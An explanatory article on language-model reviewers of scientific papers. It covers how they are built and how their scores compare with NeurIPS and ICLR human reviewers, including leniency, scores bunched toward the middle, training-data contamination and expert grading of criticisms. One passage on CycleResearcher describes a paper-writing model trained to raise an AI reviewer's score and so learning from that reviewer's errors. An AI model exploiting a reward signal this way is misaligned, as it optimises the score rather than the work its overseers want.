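# Language-model reviewers of scientific papers: agreement with human reviewers, bias, manipulation and use as training rewards

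## How a language-model reviewer works and how its judgments are measured

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a pipeline built on one, that reads a scientific paper and returns a written review, a score or both. Before 2023, such systems did only parts of this job, such as predicting from a paper's abstract and metadata whether a conference would accept it. Language models then became able to process whole manuscripts, and *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists more than twenty systems. Large conferences have run AI reviewers on live submissions, authors use them to check drafts, and some projects that automate research use their scores to select or train the models that write papers.

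Most tests of language-model reviewers compare them with human peer reviewers, usually those of machine-learning conferences.

### Peer review at a machine-learning conference

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. Two of the largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit an anonymous paper by a fixed deadline, and the organisers assign it to volunteer reviewers, typically three or four. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, each reviewer summarises the paper, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and rates its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 (an educated guess) to 5.

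The authors reply to the reviews in a rebuttal, and the reviewers discuss it and may change their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, weighs the reviews in a meta-review and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs and the program chairs, who run the conference, even out the decisions across batches. In 2021 NeurIPS had more than 8,000 reviewers and 708 area chairs, and accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions (25.6%). ICLR grew from 489 submissions in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, according to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026). The supply of qualified reviewers has not kept pace, which is a large part of the case for AI reviewers.

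NeurIPS and ICLR both run on OpenReview, a website that also serves as their public archive. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if the authors opt in. ICLR's archive is far more complete. The copy Huang used holds 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. ICLR accepted 11,213 of those papers and rejected 17,426, and authors withdrew the other 7,474. Testing whether an AI reviewer can tell accepted papers from rejected ones requires both kinds, so ICLR is the usual source of test data.

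OpenReview overwrites early scores, so the public ones date from after the rebuttal and discussion. An AI reviewer that reads only the paper therefore has to match scores that humans settled on after reading the authors' reply and one another's comments. Authors tend to withdraw papers that are heading for rejection, which removes many weak papers from the accept/reject record. They withdrew a quarter of ICLR's 2025 submissions. ICLR has also changed its scoring scale repeatedly, from ten points to four in 2020, back to ten in 2021, and then to six.

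### How an AI reviewer is built

In the simplest design, a single prompt gives the model the paper's text, the conference's reviewing guidelines and a request to fill in the review form. The model returns a review with a numerical score. Wu and colleagues report that reviews made this way tend to be generic and overly positive, and that models often don't follow the required format.

A common refinement is to run the prompt several times and merge the results. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the best-known example, the Automated Reviewer in The AI Scientist, a system that generates machine-learning papers from idea to manuscript. Following the NeurIPS guidelines, the model writes five separate reviews, each with scores for soundness, presentation, contribution, overall quality and confidence, lists of strengths and weaknesses,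 and an accept or reject verdict. A further call to the model, prompted to act as area chair, takes all five reviews as input and produces the final decision. Combining five reviews removes some of the randomness of a single run, but it can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

Staged pipelines break the work into parts. DeepReview, one of the systems in Wu and colleagues' survey, first checks novelty, then reviews the paper along several dimensions, then checks whether its own comments are sound. MARG uses a leader model that assigns the paper's experiments, clarity and impact to separate worker models. Some pipelines add tools, such as literature search or the ability to open files. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, gave their agents access to each paper's main text, supplementary files, figures and submitted code, and capped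 each review at five criticisms, each with quoted evidence. One criticism, which an agent could not have made from the PDF alone, concerned a chemistry method that relies on solving an eigenvalue problem. The agent quoted the line of submitted code that passes a matrix to a standard solver unchecked, and the solver's documentation on how that can fail.

The last design changes the model itself. Some developers train a model to reproduce human reviews, as with OpenReviewer, a small open model from Meta's Llama family trained on 79,000 expert reviews. Others use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. Remor's reward, for example, combines measures of how critical, relevant and actionable a review is. Training on human reviews fixes the format problem and makes the scores more like human scores, but the model also learns whatever habits the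 human reviewers had.

### What people do with the output

The least consequential use of a language-model reviewer is to give advice. Kim and colleagues offer a free service that reviews manuscripts before submission, and researchers can ignore any comments they think are wrong. Language models can also advise human reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) set up a randomised experiment on this in OpenReview for its 2026 conference, with three conditions: no AI help, open-ended access to a language model, and access with more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the resulting reviews without knowing which condition each came from.

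In the second use, people consider the AI review alongside the human reviews when making a decision. The largest case so far is the AAAI-26 conference, which produced AI reviews for all 22,977 main-track submissions.

A filter goes further than an input because the model's score alone determines whether a person reads the paper. In *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues describe an early form in which a model's prediction that a paper will get poor reviews informs an editor's first screening. The prediction is still an input if the editor also looks at the paper, and becomes a filter if nobody does.

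The fourth use is as a training reward. In CycleResearcher, one model learned to imitate human review scores, and its scores then became the training signal for a second model that writes papers. No human reads the papers during training, and the writing model is adjusted toward whatever raises the score. It therefore also learns from reviewer errors that a human author would ignore if the review were only advice.

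### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

Language-model reviewers are judged against human reviewers, and NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent human reviewers are. In 2014, program chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists, so about half the accepted papers would have been different under the other committee. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) cautioned that this estimate rests on about 40 papers per committee, and that the true overlap could be anywhere from roughly 38% to 62%.

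The 2021 program chairs repeated the test on a larger scale, as described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They picked 10% of papers at random and sent two copies of each to separate sets of area chairs and reviewers, who did not know about the experiment. Among the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the two committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0%. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted and accepted 14.9% of the papers the other rejected.

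Much of this disagreement is noise over borderline papers. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if a "reject" that the area chair had marked as open to an upgrade counts as consistent with an ordinary acceptance, and likewise for acceptances open to a downgrade. The organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had split. In 48% of responses the area chair called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they said the other committee was right. But agreement was no better among the papers the committees liked best. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers chosen for talks and "spotlights", one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with three in common. Some authors replied more fully to reviewers who had scored them higher, which may have skewed the comparison.

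Other evidence also suggests that human reviewers often disagree. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a mean κ of about 0.17 between journal reviewers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a single-author preprint, Huang estimates from public scores that two ICLR committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat overestimated how consistent the committees were.

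### Measures of agreement

Studies of AI reviewers compare either scores or decisions. For scores, let xᵢ be the AI reviewer's score for paper i and yᵢ the average human score, with x̄ and ȳ the means over all n papers. The correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

and the score gap is the average distance between the two:

gap = (1/n) Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|

Correlation and the average gap between scores can give very different pictures of a reviewer's agreement with humans. Suppose humans give four papers 3, 4, 5 and 6. A reviewer who gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9 has a correlation of 1 with the human scores but an average gap of 3 points. A reviewer who gives every paper 4.5 has an average gap of only 1 point but does not distinguish between the papers at all. This matters in practice because *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three language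 models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions and found that the models used a narrower part of the scale.

Some studies rescale all scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtract the gap from 1 to get an "alignment" score. On 504 ICLR 2026 papers, *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared one held-out human reviewer per paper with the average of the others and found an alignment of 0.835, which means a typical gap of about a sixth of the scale. An AI reviewer that gives scores near the middle can get a higher alignment score without ranking papers any better than the human did.

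Measures for accept-or-reject decisions use four counts: the papers that both the humans and the tested reviewer accept (a), that only the tested reviewer accepts (b), that only the humans accept (c) and that both reject (d). In the 2021 experiment, treating one committee as the humans and the other as the tested reviewer gives a = 99, b = 96, c = 107 and d = 462, excluding 118 papers that authors withdrew. The table gives each measure for the tested committee and for two reviewers who decide without reading the papers.

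| Measure | Formula | Second committee | Reject everything | Accept everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 73.4% | 73.0% | 27.0% |
| False-acceptance rate | b / (b + d) | 17.2% | 0% | 100% |
| False-rejection rate | c / (a + c) | 51.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 − (false-acceptance rate + false-rejection rate) / 2 | 65.4% | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.49 | 0 | 0.42 |

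Plain accuracy is nearly useless because a real committee is barely more accurate than a reviewer that rejects every paper. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the accepted and rejected groups equal weight. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the tested reviewer's acceptances that the humans also accepted, and recall, the share of the humans' acceptances that the tested reviewer also accepted. F1 depends heavily on the share of papers the humans accepted. Accepting everything scores 0.67 on a test set where humans accepted half the papers, well above the human committee's 0.49 on the NeurIPS mix. F1 values from test sets with different acceptance rates are therefore not comparable.

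Lu and colleagues use this experiment as the human benchmark for their Automated Reviewer, reporting a balanced accuracy of 0.66 for the humans and 66% to 69% for the Automated Reviewer. Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a reviewer makes more often. A reviewer with the second committee's two error rates swapped would still score 65.4%, but it would accept more than half of the papers that humans rejected. That may not matter much to an author who wants comments, but it matters a great deal if the reviewer is used as a filter or a reward.

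### What agreement with human decisions can prove

The consistency experiments imply a limit on how closely any reviewer can match human scores. In 2021 the two committees' average final scores for the same paper correlated at 0.586. If each average combines something both committees would see in the paper with noise private to each, a reviewer who knew the common part exactly would correlate with one committee's average at only √0.586, or about 0.77. Agreement is also limited when reviewers choose the better of two papers, a common test for models meant to serve as rewards. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) puts the agreement of independent human reviewers on such pairs at 61.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

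The gap between 0.59 and 0.77 also means that an AI reviewer can agree with a committee better than a second committee does without being a better judge of science, because its scores may only be less noisy. To exceed 0.59, it has to track what human reviewers have in common, which includes their tastes and blind spots as well as whatever they get right about the paper.

Cortes and Lawrence write that "Consistency does not imply correctness." Two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree with each other, but both would be wrong. To estimate correctness, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05) and a weak correlation among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers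 than good ones. They acknowledge that citations are a crude measure of quality, but if the measure is roughly right, matching human scores on the stronger papers is weak evidence of good judgment.

This caution applies more strongly to panels of AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models agree with one another more than the human committees at NeurIPS did, and takes this as evidence that the models' judgments are more reliable. But several runs of one model will agree partly because they share the same errors. Agreement between models from different families was less consistent, and in some cases worse than a random baseline.

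Low agreement with human reviewers is easier to interpret than high agreement. An AI reviewer whose balanced accuracy is near 50%, or that accepts most of the papers human committees reject, is missing something that even noisy human reviewers catch. Agreeing with humans as often as they agree with each other is weaker evidence, and it covers only the verdict. Kim and colleagues point out that two reviews can make the same recommendation while naming entirely different problems, and one of them may be wrong about every problem it names.

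## Comparison with past conference scores and decisions

Researchers can use ICLR's public archive to compare an AI reviewer's verdicts on submitted papers with the conference's own. The best-known claim that an AI reviewer performs as well as human reviewers is based on such a comparison.

### The Automated Reviewer

Lu and colleagues make that claim for the Automated Reviewer, which they built on o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They ran it on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, a period the model's training data may cover, and on a second set from 2025, which is too recent to be in that data. The table compares the results with their human benchmark, the second committee in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The F1 scores for accepting every paper follow from the conference's acceptance rate.

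| | NeurIPS 2021 committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of test papers the conference accepted | 27% | 35% | 44% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| False-acceptance rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False-rejection rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| F1 from accepting everything | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

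The Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy equals or slightly exceeds the committee's, but it makes the opposite mistakes. On the 2025 papers, its false positive rate equals the committee's false negative rate, and vice versa.

Suppose a conference receives 100 submissions and 32 of them deserve acceptance, which was ICLR's acceptance rate in 2025. With the error rates in the table, the Automated Reviewer and the human committee would sort them like this:

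| | Good papers accepted | Bad papers accepted | Good papers rejected | Bad papers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Reviewer | 27 | 35 | 5 | 33 |
| Human committee | 15 | 12 | 17 | 56 |

The Automated Reviewer and the committee both have a balanced accuracy of 65.5%. The Automated Reviewer accepts 62 papers, nearly twice as many as there are good papers, and more than half of those 62 are bad. The committee accepts 27, of which 12 are bad, but it rejects more than half of the good papers. An editor whose main worry was losing good work might reasonably prefer the Automated Reviewer, but one who wanted to keep bad papers out would not.

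A stricter cut-off might fix this, since the Automated Reviewer also gives each paper an overall score from 1 to 10, but the published figures don't show whether it would. Lu and colleagues report an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper ranks above a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The Automated Reviewer's AUC is 0.69 on the older papers and 0.65 on the 2025 ones, the same as its balanced accuracy to within rounding. AUC equals balanced accuracy when the only output is accept or reject, so these values don't measure how well the 1-to-10 scores rank papers.

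The Automated Reviewer's clearest apparent advantage over the humans is its higher F1, and Lu and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant. Much of that difference comes from the share of accepted papers in each test set. If the Automated Reviewer kept its 2025 error rates on the NeurIPS papers, of which the conference accepted 27%, its F1 would be 0.51 against the committee's 0.49. If the committee kept its error rates on a set with 44% accepted papers, its F1 would rise to 0.57, which is still lower than the F1 from accepting every paper.

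The human figure also comes from a different conference and a different task. The NeurIPS committee saw the authors' replies and had to match another committee at the same conference, while the Automated Reviewer read only the papers and had to predict decisions at ICLR. The same skill would earn a lower score at ICLR if decisions there are noisier than at NeurIPS, and a higher score if they are less noisy. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not exact, but they made it because the NeurIPS experiment is the only modern measurement of human consistency.

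### Leniency

A lenient reviewer would be expected to have a high false-acceptance rate, and several studies found that models from 2024 and 2025 gave lenient scores. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on papers with OpenReview scores. When the models read the full text, their average scores ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10, while the human medians were mostly between 3 and 7.

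The study's two headline figures, a correlation of about 0.15 with human scores and inflation of 3 to 5 points, both need qualification. The correlations come from an experiment that gave five models only the title, keywords and abstract of 26,391 papers. The highest was 0.153, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.001. Human reviewers had scored the whole paper, so these low correlations are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. For the full-text runs, Akella and colleagues report the average gap between the model's score and the human median, which ranges from 2.1 points for gpt-oss-120b to 3.4 for Llama-3.3-70B. A model's average inflation can't be larger than its average gap, so it was below 3 points for four of the nine models and at most 3.4 for the other five.

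The models' errors were largest, at 4.5 to 6.2 points, on papers that humans scored 3 or below. On papers that humans scored 7 or above, the errors were only 0.55 to 1.02 points. Akella and colleagues conclude that the models evaluate strong papers reasonably well, but this doesn't follow, because a reviewer that gave every paper an 8 would show the same pattern without distinguishing strong papers from weak ones. It would be 6 points off on a paper that humans scored 2 and half a point off on one they scored 7.5.

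*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models, released between July 2024 and May 2026, with human reviewers on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, which all used a 10-point scale. It measured leniency as the model's score minus the average human score, averaged over papers. Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.50 points higher than humans did on ICLR 2023, 1.81 higher on ICLR 2025 and 2.43 higher on NeurIPS 2022. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen models from Alibaba also scored papers well above the human average. One of the Qwen models, Qwen3.5-9B, is the only open-weight model from 2026 in either study, and it is small, so neither study shows how the largest recent open-weight models behave.

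An average can hide how poorly a lenient model separates strong papers from weak ones. Li and colleagues' ICLR 2025 sample had equal numbers of talks ("orals"), spotlights, posters and rejected papers. Llama-3.3-70B gave 97% of these papers a score of 8 or more, and 8 on ICLR's scale means a good paper that should be accepted. Even if every accepted paper got at least an 8, nearly nine in ten of the rejected ones must have too.

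Most of the 12 models also gave higher confidence ratings than the human reviewers, typically by 0.3 to 0.8 points. Akella and colleagues found that the open-weight models rated their own confidence at 0.7 to 1.0 on a normalised scale whether their score was close to the human one or several points off. Filtering out an AI reviewer's low-confidence scores would therefore remove few of its mistakes.

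### GPT-5.4 and the limits of the leniency claim

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, doesn't fit the pattern of AI reviewers being more lenient than humans. Li and colleagues found that it scored papers 0.45 points below human reviewers on ICLR 2023 and 0.54 below on ICLR 2025. Its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, scored below the human reviewers on all three sets of papers.

Much of GPT-5.4's shortfall could come from undervaluing strong papers, so it isn't necessarily tough on weak ones. Three quarters of the ICLR 2025 sample were accepted papers and half were orals or spotlights, which the conference had singled out as its best. GPT-5.4 gave only 4% of the sample a score of 8 or more. Undervaluing strong papers can't be distinguished from strictness using an average over all the papers.

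A breakdown by decision can. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026. Each oral had a poster and a rejected paper on a similar topic, so that differences in subject would not pass for differences in quality. The researchers removed the decision from the PDFs, turned off web search and had each model write one review per paper. The median scores were:

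| | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers the same median score as human reviewers did, and scored significantly lower than humans only on orals. Gemini 3.1 Pro was lenient in every category and gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8. The study reports medians and distributions rather than error rates, so it doesn't show how many rejected papers GPT-5.4 would have accepted.

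None of the three models gave orals significantly higher scores than posters, while human scores separated the two clearly. This comparison favors the humans, because their scores are averages over several reviewers and helped determine which papers became orals, whereas each model wrote one review per paper and could choose from only six scores. The exact significance levels may also be unreliable, because the test statistics for accepted against rejected papers fit samples of about 100 and 50, but the study reports 200 and 100.

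### Scores drawn towards the middle

A reviewer whose scores bunch together will look lenient on weak papers and harsh on strong ones. For example, a reviewer that gives every paper a 5 is one point above the human median for rejected papers and a point and a half below the median for orals, using the medians above. Its average gap from human scores is therefore positive in a sample of mostly weak papers and negative in a sample of mostly strong ones. Differences in the mix of papers probably explain some of the disagreement over whether AI reviewers are lenient.

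Model scores consistently bunch toward the middle of the scale. In the ICLR 2026 comparison, human reviewers used the whole scale from 0 to 10, but none of the three models gave a 0 or a 10. The newest models do the same on a shorter scale. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), a single-author preprint from November, tested 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 24 submissions to ICLR 2027, whose review form runs from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, compared with 60 of 72 human reviews of the same papers.

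Some models' scores varied even less, with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each giving 23 of the 24 papers a 2. Guo also gave the models papers that had won awards at major conferences, excluding any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 16 of 20 award papers a 1 or a 2, and GPT-6 Astra 18 of 20. If used as filters, OpenAI's recent models would wrongly accept few papers, but only because they reject nearly every paper.

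Comparisons that use only ratings can substantially understate how well the same models rank papers. After each review, Guo asked the model to estimate the paper's percentile among all ICLR submissions. On a set of ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, the ratings of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra separated accepted from rejected papers with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, which is about chance. Their percentiles reached 0.66 and 0.72. Gemini 4 Argon went from 0.84 with ratings to 0.92 with percentiles. The set started from only 40 papers and mixed orals with clear rejections, which makes the task easier than at a real conference.

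Percentiles also compare fairly well with a human reviewer. For each paper in a second batch, Guo set one human reviewer aside and correlated both that reviewer's score and the model's percentile with the average score of the other two. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.44 on 99 papers, compared with 0.23 for the single human. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32 on 119 papers, compared with 0.14. The uncertainty intervals for these differences all extend slightly below zero. A percentile is a finer measure than a four-step rating, but the models' advantage was about as large when Guo reduced the percentiles to four steps.

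Developers can correct the scale of a model reviewer's scores more easily than its ranking of papers. Akella and colleagues added explicit scoring instructions to the prompt and raised the models' reasoning effort. The average gap from human scores fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2.78 to 1.85 for a Qwen model, with the largest gains on weak papers. Because they made both changes at once, it isn't clear which one narrowed the gap. Guo cites a study by Qin and colleagues in which guidance written for area chairs cut the average divergence from human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20, while the rank correlation rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

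### Why the same model gets different results

Two studies that used Claude Opus 4.6 seem to contradict each other. In one, its median score for rejected ICLR 2026 papers matched the human median. In Guo's sample of ICLR 2027 submissions, it scored 82% of the papers on the accept side of the scale, while only 31% of human reviews gave scores on that side.

Part of the difference comes from the papers. Guo also ran Opus 4.6 on the decided ICLR 2026 set, where it put only 28% on the accept side after Guo excluded reviews of papers the model had marked as ones it recognised. It accepted none of the eight rejected papers with the lowest human scores. Opus 4.6 gives a 3 to any paper it places above roughly the 42nd percentile. That threshold is low, so many more papers pass it when the set is somewhat stronger. Every model that Guo ran on both sets placed the ICLR 2027 papers 9 to 20 percentile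 points higher.

Researchers also have to decide whether to include withdrawn papers. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and authors withdrew 5,042 of them. According to *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, the conference accepted 5,352, which is 27% of all valid submissions but 39% of the papers that got a decision. Leaving out withdrawals probably explains why 44% of the 2025 papers in Lu and colleagues' sample were accepted, even though ICLR accepted only 32% that year.

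A model's accept share also depends on its instructions, including ones that the researcher didn't write. Guo ran the Claude models through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which adds its own lengthy instructions. Replacing those with a single line cut Opus 4.6's accept share from 82% to 57%. Guo's own prompt included a warning that most submissions are not accepted, and removing the warning raised the share to 95%. Telling the model that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers, and asking it to rate accordingly, raised the share to 92% instead of lowering it.

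The largest changes came from replacing a model with its successor. On the same 24 papers, and leaving out a few reviews in which the model recognised the paper, the share that each version of Claude Opus put on the accept side was:

| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Human reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 82% | 46% | 54% | 17% | 12% | 31% |

Anthropic released all five versions between February and September 2026. Google's models also fell, from 79% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, while OpenAI's stayed between 0% and 29%. Because 24 papers is a small sample, Guo repeated the comparison on randomly drawn submissions, with the analysis fixed in advance. Opus 4.6 put 62% of 183 papers on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put 10%, and no paper moved up. Re-running the same version moved very few papers, so chance variation between runs can't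 explain the drop.

This limits how far any claim about leniency generalizes. A conference that flagged every paper with an AI rating below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers using Opus 4.6 and 21 of 24 using Opus 5.5. The two versions ranked papers more consistently than they rated them, with percentiles that correlated at 0.73 on 57 further submissions. Guo suggests that each version's own top 30% is a more stable cut-off than a fixed score. The two versions made the same decision on about 46 of 56 papers with this cut-off, up from 32 with raw ratings, a level no better than chance. However, switching to percentile cut-offs did not measurably improve agreement with the initial human scores.

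To find the source of the change, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews and had each version rate the critiques that remained. Averaged over the two raters, critiques by Opus 5.5 got an accept-side rating 35 percentage points less often than those by Opus 4.6. The drop was also 35 points when GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from another company, did the rating. So the newer version had written more damaging critiques as well as giving lower scores. The remaining gap came mostly from the final step of assigning a score, because Opus 4.6 gave papers much higher scores in its reviews than it gave its own critiques when it saw them alone.

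Differences between companies and model sizes are just as large. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) ran six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers, and their average ratings ranged from 3.95, for a Claude Haiku model, to 8.43. Four of the six rated 80% to 99% of the papers a weak accept or better, while the other two, both Claude models, did so for 7% and 17%. Rank correlations between reviewers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, so some pairs barely agreed even on which papers were better.

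According to Guo, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.82 for a language-model score on 300 decided ICLR submissions, well above the Automated Reviewer's 0.65, though the latter is based only on yes-or-no verdicts on different papers. The same work cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which has not been peer reviewed, that language models wrote about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews in full. If that is roughly right, some of the agreement between AI reviewers and recent "human" scores is agreement between language models.

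### Papers the model has seen in training

ICLR papers, reviews and decisions are public, so a language model's training data may include them, a problem researchers call contamination. An AI reviewer could then reproduce a memorized decision, and its test score would be weak evidence of how it would judge a new paper.

Lu and colleagues tested for contamination by comparing the two periods. Balanced accuracy fell from 69% on the 2017–2024 papers to 66% on the 2025 papers, and they conclude that contamination had at most a minimal effect. The margins of error are 4 and 3 points, so the drop could be noise. The whole drop came from a higher false-acceptance rate, so it could also reflect changes in the papers or in ICLR's standards over those years. The 2025 figure is safer to quote because memorization can't have raised it.

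Some newer models do remember papers. Guo gave models only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported recognising 28 and named the correct first author in all 27 cases where it gave a name. Claude Fable 5.2 reported recognising 24 and also got every author right. Neither reported recognising any of 20 invented titles. The recognised papers included rejected and withdrawn ones, so leaving famous papers out of a test set doesn't make it safe. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none of the 60.

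It is less clear whether memory changes the decision. Opus 5.5 accepted 5 of the 14 papers it marked as recognised in its reviews, the same number Guo predicted from how it treated similar papers. Guo also cites Konan and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.5 predicted acceptance no better on papers it recognised than on others.

Opus 4.6 marked 11 of the decided papers as recognised and accepted all 11, where Guo expected it to accept about 5. The separate title test had found no sign that it knew any of them. ICLR had rejected three of the 11, and authors had withdrawn a fourth. The model also marked 19 ICLR 2027 submissions as recognised, but all of them first appeared online months after its release, so it can't have seen them in training. The field in the review form probably measured something closer to approval than to memory, so excluding papers that a model reports knowing may remove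 the ones it rates highly and leave real contamination in place.

Models are most likely to have seen the papers in older test sets during training. Two thirds of the papers in Li and colleagues' sample come from NeurIPS 2022 and ICLR 2023, all of them public more than a year before the first of the 12 models came out. Akella and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's scores correlated with citations over five years at 0.21, compared with 0.14 for human scores, and suggest that models may pick up signals of merit that reviewers miss. But these papers had been public and cited for years before the model was trained, while the human reviewers scored them before anyone had cited them.

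Researchers can choose models whose training data ends before the papers appeared, as in the ICLR 2026 comparison of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They can also collect the AI reviews before the decisions exist. Guo did this for ICLR 2027, using up to 1,000 randomly drawn submissions and an analysis plan fixed and timestamped in advance. The conference's decisions are due on 16 December 2026. The main question is whether a model's percentile predicts acceptance as well as one human reviewer's first score does. Under the plan, an AUC within 0.05 of the human's counts as comparable, and a difference of at least 0.10 counts as better or worse.

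## Expert grading of individual criticisms and tests with planted errors

A model's percentiles could predict ICLR's 2027 decisions well even if its criticisms were poor. Two reviewers might both give a paper 4 out of 10, one after noticing that the method was tuned on the test data and the other only because they wanted more citations.

*Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, reports preliminary results in which an experienced editor rated 35 reviews of five BMJ submissions, 25 by language models and 10 by human reviewers. On a five-point scale for identifying strengths and weaknesses, the models averaged 4.12 and the humans 2.70. The sample is very small, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are old. An overall rating also doesn't show which criticisms are true, so a fluent review with several false claims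 could still score well.

Other researchers have checked individual criticisms, either by having scientists grade each one or by inserting a known error into a paper and counting how often reviews mention it.

### Grading 2,960 criticisms

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues published a study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 review items on 82 papers. A review item is one criticism of one aspect of a paper. *Nature* and its sister journals had published all the papers, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*. Their subjects ranged from particle physics to neurology. The researchers picked papers whose reviews were public and whose authors had posted the original manuscript online, so that the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers. They split the human reviews into items by hand, following the reviewers' bullet points and numbering.

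Three agents, running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each wrote one review per paper. The scientists then graded each item, human or AI, on up to three questions:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt counted as "not correct".
2. If it is correct, how significant is it? The choices were significant, marginally significant (a typo, say) and not significant, meaning the review would be better without it.
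3. If it is correct and at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence or reasoning for it?

An item is "fully positive" if it is correct, gets the top grade for significance and has enough evidence. Each scientist also picked the paper's best and worst human reviewer. Averaged over papers, the results were:

| | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
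| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the smaller leads of the other two models are not. All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the best human did. They offset this with higher ratings for the significance of their criticisms, because the scientists thought many of the best human reviewers' correct points were minor.

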